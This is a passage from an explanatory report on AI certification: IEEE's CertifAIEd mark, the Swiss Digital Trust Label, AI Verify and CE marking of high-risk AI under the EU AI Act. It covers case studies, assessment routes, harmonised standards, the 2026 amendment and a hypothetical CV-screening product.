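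Wien Energie's customer service received more than 1,000 e-mails a day. Staff skimmed each one and assigned it to one of about 15 categories, which took a whole working day even at less than 30 seconds per message. Wiener Stadtwerke trained a model on several hundred thousand e-mails that its staff had already sorted. The model now chooses the category, but a person still reads every e-mail, decides what to do and replies. If the model labels a billing complaint as a change of address, the wrong team gets the message and the customer probably waits longer.

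A panel of five IEEE experts studied the system and rated how likely it was to undermine each of 26 ethical values, among them dignity, trust and the avoidance of discrimination. They concluded that the risk was low and that accountability was the most relevant set of criteria. IEEE sent Wiener Stadtwerke a list of 43 criteria to address. Some were technical, such as error analysis and reducing false positives, and others concerned the organisation, such as avoiding "inaction, delay and indifference".

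Wiener Stadtwerke answered with a 150-page Case for Ethics. Its evidence included system architecture, screenshots, strategy papers, minutes, organisation charts and the results of data analysis, according to *KI in der öffentlichen Verwaltung* (Neppel, Schabus and colleagues, 2022), a set of slides from an Austrian government meeting. The panel commented on each criterion, suggested improvements and confirmed that the case justified certification.

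Since error analysis was one of the criteria, the panel presumably saw some evidence of how often the program chose the wrong category. Schabus's account doesn't give an error rate or any maximum that IEEE would have accepted, and it doesn't mention any test that the panel ran itself. If the program misfiled 5 per cent of 1,000 e-mails a day, 50 customers would be in the wrong queue each day, and nothing public about the mark rules that out. The mark attests that five experts found the holder's written case adequate on 43 points of accountability. This is reasonable scrutiny for a program that only sorts mail for human readers, and arguably more than it needed.

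Public descriptions of the mark are less careful than the assessment. Wiener Stadtwerke tells the public that the certification programme, under its earlier name, is meant to ensure "transparency, privacy and more". Its deputy director general, Peter Weinelt, said that data protection must come first and that this was why the group had its program certified. IEEE still quotes him on the scheme's marketing page. Yet the panel chose the accountability criteria, not the sets for privacy or transparency. Accountability overlaps with privacy, for instance in requiring someone to be responsible for data protection, but a customer who reads Weinelt's words will think that IEEE mainly examined privacy.

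Vienna's software may have been assessed for bias two years before it was certified. The bibliography of the bias criteria lists a draft report from September 2019 on a trial assessment of software for categorising customer e-mails, but it doesn't name the software. Even if the software was Vienna's, the 2021 mark is still based on accountability.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. IEEE's public accountability document gives only the top-level criteria and labels every requirement in its table as one for high-impact systems, so nobody can reconstruct the 43 criteria for Vienna from it. In a comment on Schabus's article, a reader considering the scheme asked for the full report, or at least the lists of values and criteria.

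The scheme has since been applied to higher-stakes software. Euro Security's *TÜV SÜD issues certificate for ethically responsible Artificial Intelligence applications to Digicust* (2024) reports that the German testing company TÜV SÜD spent roughly a year assessing an Austrian start-up's customs-clearance software under CertifAIEd. A mistake by such software could let an unsafe product into the country. The article says the process covered technical features as well as ethical aspects, but gives no test results.

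### A label for the public

The Swiss Digital Initiative, a foundation, designed the Digital Trust Label for people who won't read a Case for Ethics. EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, led the work on the criteria. In EPFL's article *A label for digital responsibility*, the foundation's president, Doris Leuthard, compares the label to an organic label and a table of nutrition facts. Most of the criteria concern how a provider designs and runs its service, so the label is more like an organic label, which covers how a farmer produced the food, than a nutrition table, which lists measured amounts of contents such as sugar.

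The Swiss Digital Initiative's *Digital Trust Criteria* (2024) contains 43 criteria, up from 35, with additions that respond to generative AI. Fourteen concern security, nine data protection, thirteen reliability and seven fair treatment of users. Many are exact. For example, the provider must encrypt data sent over the internet, may not tick consent boxes in advance, and must report personal data breaches within 72 hours. An auditor can clearly determine whether a provider meets each of these requirements.

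The criteria on AI outputs are less strict. The provider must make "best efforts" to stop a model from revealing personal data, and to keep personalised content from reinforcing harmful biases or misinformation. It must also have policies for reviewing fairness and improving accuracy, and a way to assess how accurate and robust its algorithms are. None of the criteria sets a minimum accuracy. An older criterion, which applies to all services, comes closest to a requirement on behaviour. It says a service must operate "in strict accordance" with its published description. The wrong answer the tenant received would break this rule if Lodger's description promised correct legal advice, but not if it promised general information that may contain mistakes.

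Some of the criteria could still have helped the tenant. The company would have had to tell her plainly that she was dealing with an AI system and where it might be unreliable. She could also have asked for a person to review the answer, and one of the housing lawyers might then have stopped her from withholding her rent. But she would first have needed to doubt the answer. A seal of trust beside the chat window makes that less likely, especially if she knows the Swiss Digital Initiative's leaflet, which says that a service that meets all the criteria "is considered to be trustworthy". The criteria don't address users' overreliance on the label, although they prohibit interfaces that encourage users to rely on a service too much.

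*Digital Trust Label Certification*, by the Swiss testing and certification company SGS, explains how a service gets the label. SGS audits the service for a fixed price, and a panel of experts reviews the findings. The service must meet every criterion to get the label, which lasts three years. SGS's page still refers to 35 criteria, so a buyer who cares about the AI criteria should ask which version the auditors used.

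UZH Digital Society Initiative's *Digital Trust Label* describes a debate at the University of Zurich where André Golliez of the Swiss Data Alliance questioned how transparent the award process was. He also suggested that existing law, such as the EU's data protection rules, might be enough. His point about the law is strong for the criteria that largely repeat legal duties, although a label can still show that someone has checked whether a company obeys the law. His concern about transparency has become more pressing since January 2025, when the foundation handed the label over to SGS, as SGS's *Starting the Next Chapter for the Digital Trust Label* (2025) reports. SGS had long audited services for the label and now owns it too. The expert panel could be a check on SGS, but its value depends on who appoints the members, and SGS's description of the process leaves that out.

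### What people read into a label

Scharowski and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, studied how ordinary users respond to such labels. They interviewed 12 people and surveyed a census-matched sample of 302. A label significantly increased people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it in both low-stakes and high-stakes scenarios, with a stronger effect when the stakes were high. In the interviews, labels could ease worries about privacy and data protection, but worries about the AI's performance were harder to address.

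The interviewees' distinction fits the Digital Trust Label fairly well. The label's criteria are strict on data, which gives users some reason to worry less about their data, but loose on accuracy. The survey result is less reassuring, because people became more willing to use the AI as a whole, and using Lodger means acting on its answers as well as giving it personal data. The survey doesn't prove that people mistook the label for a guarantee of accuracy, since they may have reasoned that a company that submits to an audit is generally more careful. That inference is reasonable, but it is weaker than evidence about the answers. The scenarios were also hypothetical, and a tenant with a broken boiler may ignore the label.

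A label's issuer can try to narrow this gap by publishing results instead of a verdict. Singapore's government took this approach with AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit that it launched in 2022. A company tests its own model for fairness, robustness and explainability, and answers questions about its processes. The toolkit then produces a report that the company can show to customers, with no pass mark or certificate. The original tests suited models that classify or predict, and a separate toolkit for language models followed in 2024.

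Singapore's authorities state that AI Verify does not set ethical standards and that a tested system may still be unsafe, risky or biased. The Digital Trust Label's leaflet has no comparable disclaimer. An AI Verify report is closer to Leuthard's nutrition table, since a housing charity considering whether to recommend Lodger could see its score on the test questions and decide whether that was good enough for its clients. However, companies can run the tests themselves, which makes the result a first-party statement unless an outsider repeats them, and few tenants would read the report.

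### Process, outputs and outcomes

Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, argue that the problem extends to the whole field. They distinguish responsible AI, which concerns a company's internal processes, from trustworthy AI, which concerns real-world results that outsiders can verify. In their example, people trust a car because it has passed tests and because someone records what happens to that model on the road. The dealer's account of how carefully the factory works would not be enough.

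They also distinguish outputs from outcomes. Outputs are what a system does under controlled conditions, such as its score on a benchmark, and outcomes are its effects on people and institutions over time. Lodger's wrong answer in a test is an output, and the eviction is an outcome. AI behaviour in everyday use lies between the two. The certifier of an e-mail sorter could in principle measure all three: the error rate on old e-mails, the error rate on this week's e-mails, and how much longer customers wait when their e-mails are misdirected.

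To see what existing schemes cover, Papakonstantinou and colleagues scored ten of them. They selected the ten for variety, one from each of several categories, and worked from public documents. Besides CertifAIEd, the Digital Trust Label and ISO/IEC 42001, the ten include UNESCO's recommendation and assessment tools, the OECD's principles and guidance, the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST, and the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The others are the benchmark HELM Safety, Canada's impact assessment and the toolkits that companies build for themselves. The text of the paper mentions eight dimensions, but the published table has seven. Sorted by dimension, the scores are:

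| Dimension | Strong | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | – | The other eight | ISO/IEC 42001, HELM Safety |
| Measurement | The other seven | OECD, EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 | – |
| Assurance | EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001, CertifAIEd, Digital Trust Label | UNESCO, OECD, NIST, HELM Safety, Canada | Company toolkits |
| Life cycle | NIST, EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 | The other seven | – |
| Market signal | Digital Trust Label | EU AI Act, Canada, CertifAIEd | The other six |
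| Credibility | The other eight | HELM Safety, company toolkits | – |
| Legitimacy | UNESCO | The other seven | HELM Safety, company toolkits |

No instrument scores "strong" on impact, and Papakonstantinou and colleagues conclude that none requires evidence that an AI system benefits the people it serves. The published criteria of CertifAIEd and the Digital Trust Label support that conclusion. Both call for evidence of precautions, and in places for test results, but not for evidence that customers or tenants ended up better off.

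Other scores are harder to accept. The Digital Trust Label is rated "strong" for measurement, but its AI criteria consist largely of policies, information and best efforts, so the rating can hardly mean that auditors measure what the AI does. The label is also the only instrument rated "strong" for market signal, so the mark that the public can read most easily gives them little information about the AI's outputs. The strong signal benefits companies that want recognition, but it also spreads any misunderstanding of the label.

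The paper comes from the Digital Trust Council, which advocates certification, and it proposes a new kind of certification. (The council's name resembles the Swiss label's, but the label belongs to SGS.) The paper's finding that every existing instrument leaves a gap helps the case for that proposal, so the scores are best read as the judgement of experts with an interest in the result. Its central claim, that the schemes require no proof of benefit, doesn't depend on the scores, since anyone can check it against the published criteria.

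Under the proposal, independent bodies would assess deployed systems, compare them with one another and look for benefits as well as harms. The certificates would come in tiers, like those for green buildings. Papakonstantinou and colleagues answer the objection that companies can't yet measure outcomes by arguing that leading developers already keep test results, monitoring logs and incident records, which outsiders could verify. Such evidence would be enough for the lowest tier, and only the higher tiers would require stronger proof of good outcomes. This is practical, but a product could carry an entry-level mark without much evidence about outcomes, so buyers would need to know what the tiers mean.

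Even a top-tier certificate would solve only part of the tenant's problem. Suppose an auditor followed 1,000 of Lodger's users for a year and found that 300 got repairs sooner than they otherwise would have, while two lost their homes after bad advice. Most people would say Lodger had done much more good than harm, and a certificate of net benefit would be accurate. But it wouldn't show the two lost homes, which a tenant needs to know about when deciding whether to withhold her rent.

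### Can anyone certify that a system is ethical?

An older objection to ethics marks is that people disagree about what is ethical, so a certifier who declares a product ethical has either taken a side or said nothing definite.

Fairness is an example of this difficulty. Suppose a landlord uses software to flag applicants likely to fall behind with their rent. In each of two groups, it flags 80 per cent of those who will fall behind and wrongly flags 10 per cent of those who won't. In a group of 100 where 50 will fall behind, it flags 40 people correctly and 5 wrongly, so 89 per cent of its flags are right. In a group of 100 where 20 will fall behind, it flags 16 correctly and 8 wrongly, so only 67 per cent are right. The software makes errors at the same rates in both groups, yet a flag is three times as likely to be wrong in the second. To make the flags equally reliable, the developer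 would have to let the error rates differ. Either choice can be defended as fair, and an audit can't determine which is correct.

According to IEEE's bias criteria, nobody can avoid bias completely, and designers have to balance ethical requirements against each other, for example accuracy against differences in false positives. The developer chooses and justifies a balance, and the assessor scores how well it has done so. Two developers with opposite ideas of fairness could therefore both earn the mark.

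The standard reply is that a certifier only certifies conformity to stated criteria, so it doesn't need to settle ethics. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) describes how a value becomes something an auditor can check. A law requires AI to be fair, a standard defines fairness for a given purpose, further documents prescribe a procedure and tools for measuring it, and the certifier confirms that the system meets the definition. People argue about values earlier, when they write the law and the standard. Similarly, a kosher certifier checks food against Jewish dietary law, and shoppers who don't keep that law can still rely on the mark as a statement of fact.

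This reply holds only where the criteria are definite enough to check, and many of those in the two schemes are not. An auditor needs no view on ethics to confirm that a provider encrypts its data. But to judge whether a provider has made its best efforts against "harmful biases, stereotypes, or misinformation", the auditor must decide which biases are harmful and how much effort is enough. The auditor therefore still has to take a side in the disagreement about values, and does so in a report the public can't see.

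Who wrote the criteria also matters. Volunteers with backgrounds in fields such as law, computer science and auditing developed IEEE's accountability criteria in 16 workshops, and the published document carries a notice in capital letters that it is not an IEEE standard. Under the current procedure, the assessor and the applicant agree on which human values a product affects. The people it affects take no part in that discussion, although the bias criteria require developers to consult them directly. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want affected communities to help define what counts as a benefit. That would give the criteria more authority, but communities also disagree among themselves, so someone would still have to decide which views to adopt.

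The other condition is that the reader knows which criteria the mark stands for. Shoppers who look for a kosher mark generally do, but "ethical" already has a meaning that no scheme controls. IEEE's European page on the programme is headed "The Mark of AI Ethics", but IEEE explains below the heading that the certification assesses "the ethics governance" during design and implementation, which is much narrower. The Digital Trust Label has "trust" in its name, but Swiss Digital Initiative's *Digital Trust Label in a Nutshell* presents the label's four categories as the definition of an ethically sound service. The objection would not apply to Vienna's certificate if its holder described it as showing that an e-mail sorter met IEEE's accountability criteria for low-risk systems. People could check that statement without a theory of ethics, and few customers would mistake it for a promise about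 their privacy.

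## CE marking of high-risk AI under the EU AI Act

IEEE's mark and the Swiss label are voluntary, but the EU AI Act will make a mark compulsory for the AI systems it classes as high-risk. Providers will have to apply the CE mark, which already appears on toys and phone chargers, before they put these systems on the EU market. A provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Purely digital systems will show the mark in their interface or through a machine-readable code.

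Providers do not have to put the CE marking on high-risk AI systems yet. An amendment of July 2026 postponed the duty to December 2027 for some systems and to August 2028 for others. The mark therefore has no track record, and anyone judging it today can rely only on the rules.

The Act treats two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first group is systems with uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, from biometrics to the courts. The second is AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, or is itself a regulated product, such as diagnostic software, provided that EU law already requires a third party to assess that product. Lodger, the tenants' chatbot, probably belongs to neither group, because it advises private individuals and makes no decisions about them. In that case, the tenant facing eviction would not have seen a CE mark on it, although its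 company would have to tell users that they were dealing with an AI.

### What the provider declares

The provider signs a declaration that the system meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, and the CE mark is the visible sign of that declaration. Article 8 is a general duty to comply, in light of the system's purpose and the state of the art. The other seven articles contain the substance:

- Article 9: a process for finding and reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.
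- Article 10: suitable training, validation and test data.
- Article 11: technical documentation.
- Article 12: automatic logs of what the system does.
- Article 13: instructions that let the organisation using the system interpret its output.
- Article 14: effective human oversight.
- Article 15: an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

These requirements address AI behaviour more directly than ISO/IEC 42001 or the Digital Trust Label. They apply to a specific system, which Article 9 requires the provider to test against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, and Article 15 requires the provider to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. But the Act doesn't specify what the thresholds or the accuracy should be. At least until detailed standards exist, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants decides for itself what error rate is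 "appropriate". A CE mark on the software will mean that it met a threshold, but the buyer will have to look up what the threshold was.

A CE mark also doesn't declare that a system is ethical. In the Act's preamble, for example, EU lawmakers express serious concern about the scientific basis of systems that infer emotions from faces or voices, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. They banned such systems in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety purposes, and classified most others as high-risk. A provider can therefore earn a CE mark for a permitted emotion recogniser even though lawmakers doubted its scientific basis. Articles 9 and 10 address some ethical concerns by covering discrimination, but lawmakers decided which uses are acceptable at all when they wrote the list of bans, and a CE mark adds nothing to that judgement.

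### Three routes to the mark

The procedure depends on why a system is high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 43*, a page on its help site for the Act, gives the rules for Annex III systems.

For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, the provider must use internal control, the procedure in Annex VI. The provider checks that its quality management system meets Article 17 of the Act, checks the technical documentation against Articles 8 to 15, and confirms that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system in use match the documentation. It then signs the declaration of conformity. Nobody outside the company takes part, so this is a first-party declaration, not certification.

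The eighth area, biometrics, covers identifying people remotely, sorting them into categories by their physical features, and recognising emotions. A provider of these systems that has applied harmonised standards covering the requirements may choose between internal control and a notified body, which is a certification body that a member state has designated for this work. If the standards don't exist yet, or the provider has applied only part of them, it must use a notified body. The provider can choose any notified body unless the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, in which case a public supervisor fills that role.

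AI in a regulated product goes through the assessment procedure in the law on that product, and the assessment also covers the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Can the provider do without a notified body? |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Notified body or provider | Only with harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications, fully applied |
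| Critical infrastructure; education; employment; essential services such as credit; law enforcement; migration; justice and democratic processes | Provider | Always |
| AI in medical devices, lifts, toys and other products in Section A of Annex I | Depends on the product's own law | Only if that law allows it and such standards or specifications cover Articles 8 to 15 |
| AI in cars, aircraft, machinery and other products in Section B of Annex I | Depends on the product's own law | The AI Act's procedures don't apply |

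So no third party has to check software that ranks job applicants, marks exams, scores borrowers or assesses asylum claims. The table counts areas rather than products, and nobody yet knows how many systems each area will contain, but the July amendment suggests that notified bodies will have little work outside regulated products. It lists codes for the kinds of systems they can be designated to assess, and all three codes for Annex III cover biometric systems.

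Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, mapped the product laws one by one. They work for Germany's national accreditation body but write in their own name. They found that the procedures vary widely, with some examining only a sample product and others concentrating on the factory's quality system. Several laws let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it applies harmonised standards, as with toys and certain boats.

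They also found a gap that the lawmakers probably didn't intend. AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the product needs a third-party assessment. Most custom-made medical devices are exempt, even when a malfunction could kill the patient. AI used as a safety component in one of these devices is therefore not high-risk under this rule, and the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 don't apply to it.

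A provider can also decide for itself that its system is not high-risk. If a system falls within Annex III but only performs, for example, a narrow procedural task, the provider may conclude that it poses no significant risk and skip the conformity assessment. The provider must record its reasons and register the system in an EU database, so outsiders can at least see which companies have exempted themselves. According to the law firm Cooley, the Commission wanted to abolish this registration in 2026, but Parliament and the member states refused.

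Buyers can tell whether a notified body took part by checking for its identification number after the letters CE. Hiring software will not have this number. On a product such as a medical device, the mark and number may also relate to the rules for the device as a whole.

### What a notified body examines

The European Commission's *Annex VII* describes the full procedure, which has two parts. The notified body first assesses the provider's quality management system against Article 17, which covers how the company designs, tests and documents its AI and monitors it after release. This assessment resembles an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, but the requirements come from the Act.

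The second part concerns the individual system, and here the notified body has powers that an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor lacks:

1. It examines the technical documentation, including the provider's test results.
2. Where its task requires it, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data, if appropriate through a remote connection.
3. It may demand more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
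4. As a last resort, it gets access to the trained model and its parameters. It must first have exhausted all other reasonable means and must give reasons for the request.

A notified body may therefore issue a certificate without ever running the system, if the documents and the provider's tests convince it. The certificate's name, "Union technical documentation assessment certificate", accurately reflects this. The duty to test when in doubt is still an advance on the voluntary schemes. If Lodger were subject to this procedure and its test report covered only fluent, well-informed tenants, an assessor could ask for tests with confused tenants or run them itself. No one can say whether assessors will do this often before the first assessments.

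The model comes last in the order because its parameters are usually the developer's most valuable commercial secret. But step 3 already lets an assessor ask a chatbot 2,000 questions, which reveals more about its answers than looking at billions of parameters would.

The notified body must refuse the certificate if the system doesn't conform, and it must give detailed reasons. If the training data is at fault, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. A certificate can carry conditions. Under Article 44, it lasts at most four years for Annex III systems and five for AI in regulated products, and the provider can have it extended after a reassessment. While the certificate is valid, the notified body periodically audits the quality management system, though Annex VII doesn't specify how often, and may retest the AI system. The provider must report planned changes that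 could affect compliance, and a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment.

Jacobs and colleagues report that Europe's accreditation bodies prefer to use ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, to accredit organisations that carry out Annex VII assessments. Experience with ISO/IEC 42001 audits, which follow the rules for management systems, will therefore not automatically qualify a certifier as a notified body.

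### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

The Act's requirement of appropriate accuracy is too vague for an engineer to build to. The EU usually keeps the law general and leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. A joint committee of two such bodies, CEN and CENELEC, was given this task for the AI Act. After a standard is published, it needs two more steps to gain legal force. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first reviews whether the standard reflects the Act accurately, then has its reference printed in the EU's Official Journal.

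From then on, a system built to the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities assume it meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show that it doesn't. A provider may ignore the standard and prove compliance by other means, but that is usually harder, and in biometrics the provider also loses the option of internal control.

ISO/IEC 42001 confers no presumption of conformity with the Act, because its reference has not been published in the Official Journal for this purpose. It also covers a different subject, a company's management of AI, whereas the Act is about what one system can do to people's health, safety and rights. If Anthropic or OpenAI sold a high-risk system in Europe, its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might save it some paperwork, since many of the same records would be useful. The company would still have to go through the Act's own procedure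 for that system.

The standards are late. A timeline from the Council of the EU shows that the Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which it later moved to August 2026. To save time, CEN and CENELEC allowed AI standards to skip the final vote if a public consultation on the draft went well. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the committee then deals with comments from the consultation only in the next version, so even a sound objection made in time could leave the first version unchanged.

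The first standard to appear was EN 18286, on quality management systems. CEN-CENELEC's July announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), called it harmonised before its reference was published in the Official Journal. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, EN 18286 entered into force as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. The Commission announced the publication five days later, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, an article on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es.

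EN 18286, the first harmonised standard under the Act, supports Article 17, which covers the provider's quality management system. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it is about how a company is run. It does not cover Articles 8 to 15, which set the requirements for the AI system itself. In July, CEN-CENELEC described it as one of the first building blocks, with risk management, logging and cybersecurity among the areas for further standards. Providers can already buy EN 18286 to learn how to organise their testing, but a European standard that might specify how accurate an emotion recogniser should be is not yet available.

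Whoever writes that number will decide more about AI behaviour than the Act does, and will do so in a technical committee few citizens have heard of. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) addressed this problem in late November. The Ombudsman investigates maladministration in EU institutions and can't rewrite the standards, but a request for more openness three years into the drafting suggests that outsiders have had trouble following the process.

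### An emotion recogniser assessed by its makers

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026), a small study from Graz, illustrates a provider's own assessment in practice. It concerns the software behind RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam records a visitor's face and the plot of a film changes with the visitor's emotions. The software classifies faces as showing anger, fear, calm or surprise.

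The team used a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, in place of the missing European standards. The catalogue covers six dimensions of trustworthiness, of which the team assessed two, reliability and fairness. For lack of time, it left out others that its own analysis had also rated as medium risk. Data protection was among the dimensions it didn't assess, although the installation films people's faces.

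The original software was no longer in development, so the team rebuilt its model as a baseline. The baseline classified 53.88 per cent of faces correctly, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing. Further tests showed that its average confidence in its chosen answer was only about 27 per cent, a problem the accuracy figure had hidden. The entropy of its predictions, which measures how evenly it spread probability across the four categories, was 1.38, close to the maximum of ln 4, or about 1.386. The model therefore favoured its chosen answer only very slightly over the others. Anyone who had read only the existing documentation would have missed this, which matters because internal control under Annex VI is largely a review of documentation.

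The team then built a larger model, added a third collection of images and labelled the faces by gender, race and age group.

| Measure | Baseline | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Confidence | about 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy for women / men | not measured | 69.78% / 66.22% |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 and over | not measured | 45.61% |

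The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the two models were tested on different sets of images. If the newer model's higher confidence of 78.7 per cent is an average over all predictions, the model is now overconfident, since it is right only 68 per cent of the time. The team used software to estimate the demographic labels for the first dataset, and to the extent that the final labels also came from software, its mistakes affect the fairness figures.

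Autischer and colleagues concluded that the model satisfied the catalogue on both dimensions. It met the minimum accuracy of 60 per cent, which doesn't come from the Act, and they judged the gaps between groups acceptable. The largest gap between racial groups was 7.85 percentage points. But accuracy for people aged 70 and over was more than 20 points lower than for younger people, and the model misread over half of their faces. The team didn't correct this because it couldn't find more training images of old people and they are not the installation's main audience. It noted that the problem would have to be solved before the model could be certified for other uses.

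This is a sensible decision for an art installation, because little harm is done if the software mistakes an old man's calm for anger and the film takes a wrong turn. But the people who made the decision had also built the model, set the scope and run out of data. A company with a sales deadline would be in the same position, with more money at stake. A notified body might have reached the same conclusion, but it could have made the limitation a condition of the certificate.

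The study's "self-certification" would not have entitled RIOT to a CE mark. Autischer and colleagues point out that Fraunhofer's catalogue is not a harmonised standard, that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate wouldn't substitute for one, and that a provider would also need a quality management system, full technical documentation and a plan for monitoring the system in use. Emotion recognition is biometric, and Article 43 requires providers of biometric systems to use a notified body instead of internal control when there are no harmonised standards for Articles 8 to 15.

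### The 2026 amendment

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It delayed those rules because, according to its preamble, the standards and the national authorities were late. The new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready.

| Systems | Old date | New date |
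|---|---|---|
| Annex III (biometrics, employment, credit and so on) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption applies to the type and model, so a company that sells the first copy of its hiring software in November 2027 may keep selling identical copies for years without a CE mark. A buyer in 2029 could therefore find two similar programs legally on sale, one with the mark and one without. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

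Under the original Act, some procedures for AI in regulated products examined the AI but not the company's quality management system. The Commission's proposed amendment would have added the quality system but dropped the provisions on examining the documentation and testing the AI, so in some cases an assessor could have approved the organisation without assessing the AI itself. Jacobs and colleagues argued that both checks were necessary. The adopted amendment requires both, along with surveillance of the quality system.

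The same article also confirms that manufacturers don't have to involve a notified body merely because their product contains high-risk AI. If the product's own law lets them rely on harmonised standards instead, they can still do so, provided that standards or common specifications (which the Commission can adopt itself) cover all of Articles 8 to 15. Machinery has moved to the group of products outside the Act's procedures, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

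Notified bodies need a designation before they can work under the Act. A body applies to an authority in its member state, which checks its independence and competence and then notifies the Commission, using the new list of codes. Besides the three biometric codes, the list has eleven for AI under the various product laws and others for the technology involved, including one for emerging technologies such as AI agents. A body that already assesses products such as medical devices can use a combined procedure if the law for those products provides for one.

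To avoid a standstill, the amendment lets existing product assessors examine high-risk AI under their current status if an authority has already checked certain aspects of their independence and expertise. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the preamble, this power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would expire about half a year before the rules for products apply. The text does not make clear what happens to a body that applied on time but is still waiting for designation.

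Before the final vote, Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, expected designation procedures to begin in early 2027 at best, leaving less than two years to designate the bodies and then assess all the devices. It predicted bottlenecks and complained that lawmakers had let almost two years pass without preparing. Its members have an interest in easier designation, but their view deserves some weight because they went through the same process under the EU's medical device rules.

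The Commission's AI Office now supervises most systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems that form part of very large online platforms. If such a system needs a third-party assessment, the provider applies to the Commission, which entrusts the work to a notified body and can withdraw the task if the body does it badly. The provider still pays but can no longer choose a lenient assessor, which removes one of the main objections to companies paying for their own certificates. This will apply mainly to biometric systems from large developers, because so few Annex III systems need a notified body.

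### Should providers assess themselves?

The Act's preamble gives a practical reason for internal control. Existing certifiers know product safety, not the risks that hiring or credit software poses to people's rights, so lawmakers limited third-party assessment "at least in an initial phase". Internal control also spares firms a notified body's fees and the wait for an assessor, which might delay a small firm's product by months. If the few competent assessors had to examine every exam-marking program, they would have less time for surgical robots.

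The provider also knows its system best. In Graz, the people who found the weak confidence scores could retrain the model, which an outside assessor is not allowed to do for a client. Self-assessment has also worked tolerably well for many ordinary products, whose manufacturers risk fines, a recall and lawsuits if they sign a false declaration. Under the AI Act, authorities can demand the documentation, and fines for breaching a provider's obligations reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for small firms. Jacobs and colleagues add that a CE mark is no defence against product liability, so a careless assessment can be expensive later.

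These deterrents work best when people notice the harm. If a kettle gives its owner an electric shock, the owner knows what did it. But if a program ranks a 58-year-old woman's job application 40th out of 200 and she is rejected, she has no way of knowing whether the program treats older applicants unfairly. Finding out takes statistics on many applicants, which the provider and the employer hold. So the comparison with kettles is weaker for the systems that the Act leaves to internal control.

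Jacobs and colleagues object on more technical grounds that a single inspection before the sale proves little, because AI can change after release. How the company reacts over the following years is what counts, and an outsider can judge that only by coming back. Annex VII provides for repeated audits. Under Annex VI, the provider must monitor its system, but no one routinely audits that monitoring.

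The shortage of assessors is partly a result of the rules, which weakens it as an argument against third-party assessment. Certifiers have little reason to train people to assess hiring software if the law doesn't require third-party assessment of it. However, using a notified body doesn't guarantee compliance, because an assessor who mostly reads documents can miss a good deal. A French manufacturer of breast implants, for example, used industrial silicone without its certifier's knowledge.

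A reasonable compromise would be to start with the systems whose errors are hardest for the victims to see, such as those for hiring and credit. Under Article 43, the Commission can already move any of the seven areas to the notified-body procedure, or to parts of it, without a new law. It must consider how well internal control has prevented harm and whether enough notified bodies are available. Evidence on how well internal control has worked will have to come mainly from the market surveillance authorities and from the incident reports that providers file about their own systems.

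## When a certified system gets a new model

A conformity assessment covers an AI system as it was when assessed, but most providers keep changing their systems afterwards. The AI Act therefore has to distinguish changes that the original assessment still covers from changes that need a new one. Sifter, an invented product, illustrates both clear and unclear cases.

Sifter screens CVs for shops. Its maker rents a language model from a supplier and adds instructions, a scoring formula and an interface for recruiters. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps in such a product. The software extracts the facts from each CV, converts them into a form it can compare with the job description, scores the applicants and proposes a shortlist. A recruiter then makes the final choice. The European Commission's overview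 page, *AI Act*, lists CV-sorting software as an example of high-risk AI, so Sifter will need a CE mark from December 2027. Its maker will carry out the assessment itself.

Suppose the maker does so in January 2028. Sifter's results match those of a panel of recruiters on 900 of 1,000 test CVs, so the maker states an accuracy of 90 per cent in the instructions for use. In March, an engineer edits the prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every CV. In June, the company fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on recent applications. In September, the supplier updates the model without telling anyone. In December, the company switches to another supplier's model, and the CE mark on the screen still looks the same as it did in January.

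### The test for a substantial modification

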